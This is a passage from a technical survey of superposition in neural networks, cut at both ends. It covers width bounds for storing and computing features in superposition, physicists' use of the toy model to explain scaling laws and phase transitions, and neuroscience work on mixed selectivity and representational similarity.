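One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every two directions overlap by exactly 1/7, with a positive or negative sign. When k features are on, a feature that is off can have a reading as high as k/7, and one that is on can have a reading as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold is therefore guaranteed to separate on from off only if k is at most 3. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with six active features that the network reads perfectly with a threshold of 6/7. Some sets of four or more active features would cause errors, but only when the signs of their overlaps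 combine unfavorably.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds that linear probes also need only a width of order k log n, with high probability, for any one fixed set of active features. With a million features (n) and 10 active (k), that is about 138, close to the 115 for compressed sensing. So most of the gap that Garg and colleagues found comes from requiring the probes to work for every combination of features, and little of it comes from the probes being linear.

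That makes linear access look much more practical for a real network, but the random-input theorem assumes that features are independent. If two features often occur together, a bad overlap between them causes errors far more often than the theorem allows for. The toy networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" adjusted their feature directions to suit such pairs, but none of these theorems covers correlated features.

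### Computing features takes far more width

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) found a gap between storing features and computing new ones. The basic reason is that a network needs weights that encode how features relate to one another to compute new ones, but not to store them. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, who work at MIT and the software company Red Hat, released the paper as a preprint and have since revised it. They say that Anthropic's papers influenced their general approach, but they don't use the toy network. They took their main problem from an AI Alignment Forum post by Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni.

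In this problem, the network receives on/off features in superposition, with at most two on at a time. For each of n given pairs of features, it must compute the logical AND, which is whether both are on, and output the n answers in superposition too. Adler and Shavit want one architecture that can do this for any list of n pairs, in any order, with only its weights changed.

The lower bound comes from counting. There are n! ways to order n outputs, so the weights must hold about n log n bits to specify one of them. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has on the order of m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least of order n log n, and the width at least of order √(n log n). Ignoring constants, computing a million outputs takes a width of at least about 3,700, whereas storing a million features can be done with a width of order log n, or about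 14. Conversely, a layer of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features in this sense. Adler and Shavit call the difference between computing and storing features exponential.

Adler and Shavit extended the proof to networks that make mistakes. In the argument, Alice and Bob share a codebook that matches each message to a function. Alice sends a message by sending only the weights of a network that computes the matching function. Bob runs the network on all the test inputs and looks up which function it computes. The weights must take at least as many bits as the message, because otherwise Alice would have compressed an incompressible message. If the network errs on some share of the inputs below one half, the codebook uses only functions that differ from one another on more than twice that share. Bob can then recover the message by picking the function closest to the network's outputs,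 as in an error-correcting code.

If Bob tried random pairs of active features, nearly all the ANDs would be off, so a network that always answered "off" would look almost perfect. Adler and Shavit therefore test one input for each pair on the list.

The proof depends on the order of the outputs, which a critic could call artificial, since it hardly matters which output of a network gives which answer. Adler and Shavit also prove a version that doesn't depend on order. For lists that contain at most half of all possible pairs, and error rates below one in eight, the weights still need on the order of n bits. That implies a width of order √n, or 1,000 in the example, so the gap between storing and computing remains.

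A more serious limit is that the bound applies to an architecture that can compute every function in a large family. A trained language model is one particular function, which may need a much smaller network, so the theorem doesn't directly limit how many features Claude or GPT computes. Adler and Shavit reply that an architecture has to be able to become many different models, depending on its training data. They suggest making this precise by training the same architecture on many shuffled copies of a text and showing that sufficiently different shuffles always lead to sufficiently different models. They don't attempt a proof, and the claim isn't obviously true, since two models trained on shuffled text might well behave alike.

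### A construction that almost matches the bound

Adler and Shavit also built networks that perform this computation. The abstract of the revised paper gives their width as on the order of √(n log n), which would match the lower bound. The body gives √n · log n, which is larger by a factor of √(log n), and Shi and colleagues use that figure too. The larger figure is the one to rely on, because it is what the construction achieves. For a million outputs, it comes to about 13,800.

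Adler and Shavit's central trick is to give each AND its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel. The network sends both inputs of the AND to every neuron in the set. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off when one input is on, and receives 2 − 1 = 1 when both are on. Different channels share some neurons, so signals leak between them. Averaging over a channel makes the leaks small, and further ReLU steps round small values to 0 and values near 1 to 1. The output is then exact, so one such block can feed another without errors accumulating.

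Output channels work well when each input appears in at most about n^(1/4) ANDs. An input that appears in more would activate too many channels, so Adler and Shavit give it one reusable random code instead. They treat pairs with one input of each kind as a separate case.

All this assumes two active inputs. For k active inputs, the number of neurons needed goes up by a factor of about k·2^k, times a logarithm. With k = 10, the factor is over 10,000 before the logarithm, so the construction would need far more than a million neurons to compute a million ANDs, while giving each AND its own neuron would take only a million. The construction shows what is possible with very sparse inputs more than how to build a language model.

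Some sparsity does seem unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams observed that the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false if a single-layer network could compute such ANDs for all inputs, sparse or not, with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs. The conjecture is a standard assumption about how fast an algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

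### Why a smaller network doesn't break the bound

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) seem at first to get a better result in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* than Adler and Shavit's bound allows. They presented the work at the mechanistic interpretability workshop of ICML 2024, a large machine learning conference. They are part of the AI safety community and wanted to understand what trained networks compute, so their theorems are interpretability research even though the methods come from theoretical computer science.

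Hänni and colleagues take the question of computing in superposition from Elhage and colleagues but reject the toy model's way of reading features. The toy model decodes with one ReLU per feature, which is impossible when a hidden layer has fewer neurons than features. It also requires only a small average error, while Hänni and colleagues want a linear probe to read each feature with an error below ε on every input. They consider it too weak to require only that a probe separate "on" from "off". They show that two features can each pass that test while no further layer makes their AND separable, because the margin between on and off can be arbitrarily thin.

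Their main example is the universal AND, which means computing the AND of every pair of q input features. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two inputs in its subset are on. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. If both inputs are on, every one of these neurons activates. If only one is on, a neuron in the group activates only when its subset includes another active input, and sparsity makes that rare.

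If each input arrives on its own line, the width grows only like log⁸ q. Shi and colleagues add a useful warning about what "only" means here: for a million inputs, with logarithms to base 2, log⁸ q is about 25 billion. If the inputs arrive in superposition, the width is about √q, times more logarithmic factors. (The abstract gives the weaker figure of q^(2/3).)

The two results give very different widths, but they don't contradict each other because they concern different tasks. About 1,415 inputs have a million pairs, and the square root of 1,415 is about 38, whereas Adler and Shavit's minimum is 3,700. The omitted logarithmic factors would make a realistic width far larger than 38, but they grow too slowly to close the gap as q increases.

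| | Adler and Shavit | Hänni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Any chosen list of n ANDs, in any chosen order | All n pairs of q inputs |
| What the weights must specify | The list and its order | No choice, since the task is fixed |
| Width with inputs in superposition | Between √(n log n) and √n · log n | About √q, or roughly n^(1/4), times logarithmic factors |
| Active inputs | Two, or more at an exponential cost | Any fixed number |

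The counting argument does not apply to the universal AND, because there is only one such function for each q and specifying it takes no bits. A choice is needed only when something reads the layer, because reading a particular pair takes a probe made for that pair. The layer's width does not account for these probes. A network that had to pass a chosen million of these ANDs to its next layer, in order, would need bits somewhere to specify the choice.

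The comparison is less clear for deep networks. Small reading errors can grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternate their AND layers with layers that reduce these errors. This lets a network of width m imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about m^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit get close to m². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes their advantage to thresholding, which rounds values to 0 or 1 after each stage. Shi and colleagues doubt that the distinction between exact and approximate reading can explain the different bounds by itself, since rounding makes a reading exact whenever its error is below one half. They point to differences in tasks, depth and permitted failures. They are probably right about the published bounds as a whole, though rounding inside the network clearly helps Adler and Shavit chain their blocks.

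### Would training find these circuits?

None of the theorems shows that gradient descent finds these weights. The evidence on whether it does comes from small experiments and is mixed. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025), an independent researcher, trained networks on the universal AND, which requires computing the AND of every pair of inputs. The networks typically had 100 inputs, three of them on, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Newgas gave each input its own line and kept the readout layer large, so only neurons were scarce.

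The trained networks solved the task with a different circuit from the one Hänni and colleagues constructed. Most weights in that construction are zero, whereas every neuron in the trained networks has one of two nonzero weights for each input, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to the weights they give the two inputs. The AND can be calculated by adding the average outputs of the two groups that weight both inputs the same, then subtracting the average outputs of the two groups that weight them differently. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring other inputs, the result is 0.25 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by four gives the AND.

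Newgas has a plausible explanation for why training produces a dense circuit rather than a sparse one. A dense circuit makes each neuron noisier, but it lets the readout average over all the neurons instead of a small subset. By a rough calculation that ignores logarithmic factors, the variance of the error falls like k²/m in the dense circuit but only about like k/√m in the sparse one. Hänni and colleagues chose sparse connections because they made the errors easy to bound in a proof, a consideration that plays no role in gradient descent. Even with enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own, the trained networks spread the computation over all the neurons. With 10 or more inputs on, however, training began to produce cruder solutions that did not really compute an AND.

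There is better evidence that training finds Adler and Shavit's circuits. With Dan Alistarh, they later trained small two-layer networks on sparse lists of ANDs and found output channels in the signs of the learned weights. This is compatible with Newgas's result because each input in the 100-input universal AND takes part in 99 pairs, and Adler and Shavit recommend output channels only up to n^(1/4), or about 8. The circuit that training finds therefore seems to depend on the task, as their theory would suggest. But both experiments are tiny, and researchers dispute whether another small network, trained on a different task, computes in superposition at all.

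The universal AND may not require training. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable linear probe can read the AND of any pair from a wide enough layer with random weights. In Newgas's experiments, the readout learned a similar pattern when the first layer was frozen at random values, and training that layer improved the loss only by a constant factor. The theorem complicates the use of probes to study networks, because a probe that finds "in French and about cooking" in a language model may have found something the model computes and uses, or a by-product of mixing "in French" with "about cooking". Hänni and colleagues therefore advise caution about how many of the features that researchers extract from language models play any part in the models' computation.

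## Why did physicists use the toy model to explain scaling laws?

Theoretical computer scientists asked how wide a layer must be to store or compute a given number of features. A group around the MIT physicist Jeff Gore studied how fast the error falls as a layer gets wider while still being too narrow to keep its features apart. They hoped the answer would explain neural scaling laws, which are among the most dependable regularities in machine learning but had no agreed explanation.

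### Scaling laws and their earlier explanations

A neural scaling law is the regular fall of a model's loss as a power of its size, its training data or its computing budget. Companies use these laws to estimate how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. A well-known example comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on its model Chinchilla, in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

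L = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, and A and B are constants. The 1.69 remains however large the model or dataset becomes. Doubling the parameters multiplies the first term by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79, whatever the model's starting size.

Most earlier explanations derive the power law from properties of the data. In theories based on linear and related models, a model learns the most common patterns first, and its size determines how many it can learn. The loss comes from the patterns it hasn't learned, so if the frequency of the patterns falls as a power of their rank, the loss falls as a power of the model's size. Another theory ties the exponent to the number of dimensions, d, in which the data really varies, and predicts an exponent of 4/d for the number of parameters.

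Some theories derive the scaling law by assuming that the data already follows a power law. This leaves part of the puzzle unsolved, because the exponent depends on the data and the law disappears if the data is distributed differently. These theories also assume that a model either learns a pattern or doesn't. Superposition adds the possibility that the model represents every feature, with interference between them. Four people, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, worked on both "Toy Models of Superposition" and the 2020 OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous, but the toy models paper did not use superposition to explain them.

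### A dial for superposition

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore took up this possibility in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They kept the 2022 network, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but changed the data and the training. They made features differ in frequency, whereas Elhage and colleagues had often made them differ in importance. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, which falls as i rises. They then trained networks of different widths m and recorded how the loss depended on m.

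Liu and colleagues also needed to vary superposition without changing the data. Elhage and colleagues had increased it by making the features sparser, which also changes the task. Liu and colleagues instead used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Under strong weight decay, a feature's direction shrinks away unless the feature is active often enough for training to keep rebuilding it, so the network keeps only the common features. Under negative weight decay, which they call weight growth, the directions lengthen and every feature gets one.

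When superposition is weak, the network stores roughly the m most frequent features without interference and drops the others. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If pᵢ is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, this gives

L ∝ (m + 1)^−α + (m + 2)^−α + … ≈ m^−(α − 1) / (α − 1)

The loss therefore falls with exponent α − 1. For α = 1.5 the exponent is 0.5, so the network must be four times as wide to halve its loss. If the frequencies fall exponentially, the loss doesn't follow a power law. Liu and colleagues summarize this explanation, which is of the earlier type, as "power law in, power law out".

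When superposition is strong, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference. Liu and colleagues found that the loss is then inversely proportional to m for a wide range of frequency distributions, whether the frequencies fall linearly, exponentially or as a moderate power law.

### Why the loss falls as 1/m

The 1/m comes from a limit on how well many vectors can avoid one another. Suppose all n feature directions have length 1, and write their overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ in a table with n rows and n columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n. The table has rank at most m because the directions lie in m dimensions, and it follows that the squares of all its entries add up to at least n²/m. The diagonal supplies n of this total. The other n(n − 1) entries must supply the rest, so their average square is at least

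(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Lloyd Welch published this bound in 1974. For 10,000 features it is 0.0099 in 100 dimensions and 0.0049 in 200. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where any two overlap by 1/7. The squared overlap is 1/49, which exactly meets the bound of 25/(25 × 49).

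Random directions do almost as well as trained ones. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so the average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m. Training therefore can't improve much on random directions, at least on average, and the result barely depends on how the network arranges its features or how common each one is. Squared error grows with the squared overlap, so the loss should fall as 1/m too.

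This argument fails if a few features are far more common than the rest, because the network then gives them extra room and the directions no longer spread evenly. Shi and colleagues note that the exponent approaches 2(α − 1) when the frequencies fall steeply enough. Liu and colleagues tentatively explain this by suggesting that about m²/2 directions can keep equally small overlaps, and that the loss comes from the features beyond that number. Replacing m with m²/2 in the sum for weak superposition gives this exponent.

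The derivation is a physicist's argument rather than a proof. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on observing the toy model and did not solve it rigorously.

### The test on language models

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which α is about 1. If language models dropped rare tokens, as in weak superposition, the scaling exponent would therefore be about zero, and widening a model would hardly reduce its loss. Strong superposition gives an exponent of 1, which means loss would fall in inverse proportion to width.

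Liu and colleagues tested four families of open models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The models ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. They examined the output layer, which has one vector per token and uses these vectors to turn the model's last activation vector into a score for each token. Every token had a vector of appreciable length, and the squared overlaps between the vectors shrank as 1/m, where m is the model's width. Across the families, the loss fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04.

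An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width, where the theory predicts 50%. The gap between 0.91 and 1 is about twice the stated uncertainty. One likely reason is that designers make larger models deeper as well as wider, so a fit on width alone mixes the two. When Liu and colleagues gave depth (the number of layers, ℓ) a term of its own, they got

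L = c₁/m^0.98 + c₂/ℓ^1.15 + …

with an exponent for width even closer to 1. The Chinchilla results point the same way. The number of parameters in such models grows roughly as m^2.52, so an exponent of 0.34 for parameters becomes almost 0.9 for width. Liu and colleagues' own figure is 0.88.

These numbers rule out the simplest version of the weak regime for the output layer. They are weaker evidence about what causes the scaling, because other theories also give 1/m. For example, if many neurons perform the same task and their errors are independent, averaging over them divides the squared error by their number. Liu and colleagues reply that averaging applies in the opposite limit, with many neurons per task, while superposition concerns many features per neuron. The measured overlaps support their view by showing directly that the output layer is crowded, but they don't show that this crowding,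 rather than averaging elsewhere in the network, accounts for the loss.

### An award, and a stronger claim

The paper was one of three runners-up for the best paper awards at NeurIPS 2025, behind four winners. This was the clearest recognition that academic machine learning had yet given to work built on the toy model. The selection committee wrote that superposition "constitutes the primary mechanism governing" neural scaling laws.

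Liu, Liu and Gore were more careful than the committee. In their May 2025 preprint, they called superposition "an important mechanism", and Liu and colleagues kept that wording for a talk at a 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society. In the final abstract of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, they called it "a central driver", which is a stronger claim but still weaker than the committee's. "An important mechanism" fits the evidence best, because their formula has separate terms for width and depth, and the toy model accounts for the width term at most. They also did not study how loss depends on the amount of data.

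The credit to Anthropic varied too. The final abstract begins its description of the method with "Based on Anthropic's toy model", and the first slide of the conference talk cites Elhage and colleagues beside the 2020 scaling paper. But in the abstract for the physics meeting, the three researchers wrote that they had "constructed a toy model". The prize committee's note credited them with introducing one and mentioned neither Anthropic nor the 2022 report on the company's website that their work started from.

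### What the toy model leaves out

Liu and colleagues compare the toy model with language models by treating each token as a feature, which they call a "naive mapping". They defend it on the grounds that a text contains only a few of all possible tokens, just as an input to the toy model contains only a few active features, and that both models compress a long sparse list into a short dense vector before expanding it again. But a feature such as "this text is in French" is not a token, and Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from a model whose vocabulary must be far smaller.

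Replacing 50,000 tokens with five million features would leave the predicted exponent unchanged, because the Welch bound is close to 1/m whenever the number of features, n, is much larger than the model's width, m. The change would matter much more for where the power law ends. The Decoder reports that the researchers think the law breaks down once a model is as wide as its vocabulary, because every token can then have a perpendicular direction. If a model also has to represent millions of other features, they would still interfere at that width, and the law could continue well past it.

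Shi and colleagues object that the measurements cover only the output layer. They accept that the measurements support a particular interpretation of that layer, but not that they identify what drives the loss throughout the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how changing the width or the feature statistics affects the loss. This would be a much better test than matching exponents, because it could fail even if the loss continued to fall as 1/m.

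The toy model also has no transformer layers, the stacked layers that do nearly all of a language model's computation. Liu and colleagues respond that they wanted to isolate the loss due to representation, so they didn't need a model that predicts the next token. They also say that the softmax, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, can replace the ReLU without changing the scaling. This is a fair defense of using the toy model to explain how width affects loss, but it leaves the effect of depth unexplained.

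The same three researchers and Sara Kangaslahti studied depth in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). They found that the loss is also inversely proportional to the number of layers, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this doesn't explain why the layers are so similar. If the account of depth is right, superposition is only one of at least two causes of scaling in real models.

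Liu and colleagues also leave open why language models end up in the strong regime. They use weight growth to put their toy model there. They suggest that language models may get there because language is sparse, since predicting one token requires only a few of all possible tokens, and because the softmax is especially good at suppressing interference.

### When does a network keep every feature?

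Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, asked which regime the toy model reaches when width and sparsity determine it. They gave all features equal importance and, at first, equal frequency. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Features in one group were represented by directions of similar, substantial length, while those in the other had directions of almost zero length. As the network got wider, more features joined the represented group until it included all of them.

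The narrow networks were still in superposition, because they always represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish partial representation from full representation. They count represented features with a formula that gives r if r directions have equal length and the others vanish:

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

The fraction r/n rises smoothly to 1 and then stays there. Physicists call this a continuous phase transition, unlike the boiling of water, which is abrupt.

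The transition comes from a trade-off that one can work out for n = 10,000 features with k = 50 active on average, which is one of the cases Guo and colleagues trained. Active features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a variance σ² of 1/3. If the network drops a feature, the best it can do is always guess the feature's average. The expected squared error is then about (1 + σ²)k/n, or 0.0067, whatever the width. If it represents all the features, the error per feature is roughly

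2σ²k² log(n/k) / (mn)

which comes to 0.88/m here. At a width of 1,000, this is 0.0009, so dropping a feature costs about seven times as much as keeping it. In a very narrow network, interference makes keeping everything more expensive. The two costs are of similar size when m is of the order of

k log(n/k) = 50 × log 200 ≈ 265

using natural logarithms. Setting the two formulas equal gives about half of this, 130, but the interference formula holds only well above the transition. The calculation therefore places the change in the low hundreds without fixing it exactly. In the trained networks, the critical width did grow with k log(n/k) as the theory predicts. It is the same expression as the compressed sensing bound, although Guo and colleagues reached it by asking when representing a feature is worth the interference.

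In networks far narrower than the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so doubling k doubles the loss, and extra width reduces it only slowly. In much wider networks, the loss falls as 1/m, as Liu and colleagues had found, and grows roughly with the square of k. In the example, going from 50 to 100 active features at a width of 1,000 multiplies the predicted loss by about 3.5. The 1/m law therefore holds only in networks that are wide enough for their data.

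Nobody knows how many features a language model has (n) or how many are active at once (k), so it is hard to say whether real models are wider than k log(n/k). With a million features and 100 active at once, k log(n/k) is about 920, less than the width of most current models. With 1,000 active, it is about 6,900, more than the width of many of them. Guo and colleagues propose estimating the number of features in language from the way the loss changes. They also cite a 2026 study by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss stopped improving below a critical width of the same form.

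When some features are more frequent than others, the transition happens at a larger width and the loss is lower. Frequent features take up more of the layer's space and have less interference. Guo and colleagues measure this space with the leverage score, which Fred Zhang had raised in the comments on the 2022 paper.

### Phase transitions during learning

Interest in the toy model's phase changes began before the work on scaling. Elhage and colleagues had seen the loss stay level during training and then drop suddenly as the feature directions rearranged, but they doubted that this would carry over to real networks. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) set out to explain these drops using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter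 settings give the same outputs.

They studied six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active on each input. They derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Training slows near these points, which is why the loss levels off.

In the Bayesian version of learning, one asks which weights are most probable given S training examples. A region of weights around a polygon with loss L gets a score of approximately

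S·L + λ log S

plus a constant, and the region with the lowest score is the most probable. The number λ measures complexity. In the simplest cases, it is half the number of parameters that the solution pins down. The network has 18 parameters, 12 weights and six biases. A hexagon pins down all of them except a rotation of the whole figure, so λ is 17/2, or 8.5. A pentagon leaves the sixth feature out, and that feature's two weights and bias can vary without affecting the output, so λ is 14/2, or 7.

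The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, 0.048 against 0.069, but a higher complexity. Its advantage in loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, S, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log S. The favored shape therefore changes from the pentagon to the hexagon as the number of examples increases. Chen, Lau and colleagues predicted that this switch would happen at about 600 examples, and they saw it between 600 and 700 when they sampled probable weights by computer.

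Ordinary training showed a similar pattern. In networks that started near a square, the loss levelled off several times at values matching the known critical points, and the estimated complexity rose with each drop in loss. But training never produced the jump from pentagon to hexagon, so the team hypothesizes only that every jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis was inconclusive for two kinds of jump. The result gives a firm basis for the sudden changes in this tiny network, but little evidence about how often such changes occur in language models.

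### How fast does a crowded network learn?

The MIT group returned to training in 2026. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, used a teacher-student model, in which one network learns to imitate another whose rule the researchers have chosen. The teacher multiplies each of 1,024 features by a fixed number, i^−β for feature i, and the features' frequencies fall as i^−α. The student must do the same through a layer of width m:

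y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + b)

Here W is random and fixed, and the student learns only B and b. The study therefore leaves out how training arranges the feature directions, which was the part of the 2022 model that interested Elhage and colleagues most.

Without superposition, the student learns common features first. After a training time t, it has learned about the first t^(1/α) features, and the rest make up the loss, which falls with the exponent

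(α + 2β − 1)/α

Without superposition, the exponent is only 0.09 for α = 1.1 and β = 0. When the layer was narrower than the number of features, the exponent was about 1 in the middle of training, whatever the values of α and β. The random directions mix rare and common features, so the student improves on all of them at once. By time 1,000, a student without superposition had learned about 400 features and hardly started on the others.

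Chen, Chen and colleagues describe this as an acceleration of up to ten times, which is a ratio of exponents, not of training times. Halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training with an exponent of 0.09, and twice as much with an exponent of 1. The advantage is temporary, because the narrow student's loss eventually stops falling while the wide student keeps improving.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since the student without superposition has no ReLU or bias. This could matter because the exponent of 1 appears only when the student with superposition has both a ReLU and a bias. Chen, Chen and colleagues can explain why the features improve together, but say that the origin of the 1/t law "remains mostly elusive". Chinchilla's loss falls much more slowly with data, at an exponent of 0.28. That figure comes from comparing finished training runs, not moments within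 one run, so it doesn't refute the result, but it doesn't support applying the result to language models either.

### Why the model suited physicists

Physicists have long explained complicated systems with models that leave out nearly everything. In an appendix to their NeurIPS slides, Liu and colleagues quote a passage from Richard Feynman's lectures about physicists' habit of "taking the simplest example of any phenomenon". Another of their slides is titled "All models are wrong, but some are relevant". A physicist can treat the toy model's lack of transformer layers as an advantage if the quantity of interest, here the exponent, comes out the same without them, though an engineer may see the omission as a serious defect.

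In statistical physics, very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition. Physicists take this universality as a sign that a simple model has captured what the materials have in common. The 1/m law has the same appeal because it follows from the geometry of many vectors in few dimensions and holds for several kinds of data, whereas earlier explanations of scaling laws required a different exponent for each dataset.

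Elhage and colleagues had also already described the toy model using much of the vocabulary of physics. They drew phase diagrams, compared the model's jumps to the change between water and ice, and linked the polygons to the Thomson problem of charges on a sphere. Their network has few enough parts that researchers can solve small cases exactly and replace large ones with averages, as Guo and colleagues did when they treated interference as random noise. It also takes little compute to train, so researchers can check a formula against networks of many widths, which would take a great deal of compute with language models.

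Averaging over random directions works best when features are independent, but language features form clusters, such as the months of the year in Prieto and colleagues' network. Guo and colleagues allow correlations only if every feature relates to the others in the same way, which excludes such clusters. It is still an open question whether clusters change only the constant in front of 1/m or also the exponent.

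## What did neuroscientists take from the toy models?

Neuroscientists knew long before 2022 that a single brain cell can respond to several unrelated things, and they had their own account of why this might be useful. They took from the toy models a warning about how they compare brains with artificial networks, and some interest in sparse autoencoders. Little neuroscience research draws directly on the toy models. A handful of researchers did most of it, and none of it shows that a brain stores more features than it has dimensions.

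### Mixed selectivity

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on a combination of variables, such as which object an animal sees and which task it is doing. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a 2022 review, credits Rigotti and colleagues with coining the term for cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in memory and complex decisions. In their 2013 experiment, two monkeys saw two different objects one after the other, then had to either recognize the sequence or recall it. Four choices of first object, three of second object and two tasks made 24 conditions. One of the 237 recorded cells responded to a particular object when it was shown first, and more strongly in the recognition task.

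The useful kind of mixing is nonlinear. Suppose one neuron signals whether the object is a cup (a, either 0 or 1), another signals whether the task is recall (b, either 0 or 1), and a monkey must press a lever when exactly one of these is true. Thresholding a weighted sum of a and b can't determine when to press. Adding a third neuron with the response a + b doesn't help, because its response is already a weighted sum of a and b. A neuron that fires only when both are true, with the response ab, does help, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one is true and 0 otherwise. This neuron also adds a dimension to the population's activity, since the four activity patterns would otherwise lie in a plane.

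Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimension of the monkeys' activity by counting how many ways of splitting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. Given enough neurons like the recorded ones, the readout could learn all 2²⁴ (about 17 million), which corresponds to 24 dimensions. Simulated neurons that each responded to one variable gave fewer than eight dimensions. The dimension dropped when the monkeys made mistakes, apparently because their neurons no longer responded to mixtures of variables. A decoder could still identify both objects from the activity, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them.

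This sort of mixing may occur mostly in early learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that over days of training on a complex task, prefrontal activity became lower-dimensional and more structured, which helped the animals apply a learned rule to new stimuli.

### When mixing does harm

Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, studied neurons whose response to two stimuli is a weighted average of their responses to each one alone, as it roughly is in many visual areas. They explain the danger with two neurons and two stimuli, s₁ and s₂:

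r₁ = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂ + noise

r₂ = (1 − w) s₁ + w s₂ + noise

There is no mixing at w = 1. The sum of the two responses gives s₁ + s₂ whatever w is, but their difference gives (2w − 1)(s₁ − s₂). Mixing therefore shrinks the signal that separates the stimuli and leaves the noise as it was. If the noise in the two neurons is independent, the variance of the best estimate of s₁ grows by a factor of

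½ (1 + 1/(2w − 1)²)

This is 1.9 at w = 0.8 and 13 at w = 0.6. At w = 0.5, nothing can separate the stimuli. In a fuller model with thousands of neurons, Orhan and Ma found that mixing could reduce accuracy by several orders of magnitude, most severely for similar stimuli. Variation in the weights from neuron to neuron and some correlations in the noise reduced this loss.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) found in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that, for the same number of spikes, populations with nonlinear mixing make far fewer decoding errors than populations without it. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can hold, because cells that respond to particular combinations can make responses to similar situations more distinct, whereas averaging makes them more alike.

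Orhan and Ma also worked out when linear mixing loses no information. If the noise is independent, the two neurons' weight vectors should be perpendicular and equally long, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. Both neurons then respond to both stimuli, so they are polysemantic without superposition.

### How superposition differs

The toy model's hidden layer, h = Wx, mixes features linearly. Neuroscientists who work on mixed selectivity consider linear mixing unhelpful because it can never give the activity more dimensions than there were variables. In superposition the activity has fewer dimensions than there are features, as when the antipodal pair [1, −1] holds two recoverable features in one dimension. Nonlinear mixing can add dimensions. For example, three neurons that encode a, b and the product ab spread two variables over three dimensions.

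Research on mixed selectivity measures the dimension of population activity, whereas superposition concerns how many sparse features a decoder can recover from that activity. Activity with 100 dimensions could represent 100 features or thousands of sparse ones. Orhan and Ma's result is about recovery, so it is closer to superposition, but in their model both stimuli are always present and the difficulty comes from noise. The toy model has interference but no noise, and a brain that used superposition would have to handle both.

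The resemblance is much closer for networks that compute in superposition. The neurons in Hänni and colleagues' AND circuits essentially have nonlinear mixed selectivity. They also found that random weights can implement these circuits, and neuroscientists had already modeled mixed selectivity with randomly connected neurons.

### The same features with different scores

Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by showing both the same images and scoring how similar the responses are. In representational similarity analysis, they measure how alike one system's responses are to each pair of images, do the same for the other system, and correlate the two sets of numbers. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what superposition does to this score. (Sunny Liu and Habon Issa are at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory,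 a biology institute in New York. Yizhou Liu, who led the work on scaling laws, is a different person.)

If a system's response to an input x is Wx, the similarity of its responses to two inputs x and x′ is

xᵀWᵀWx′ = xᵀGx′

where G = WᵀW is the table of overlaps between feature directions. Liu, Issa and colleagues assume that features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. Over many inputs, the score for systems A and B then approaches

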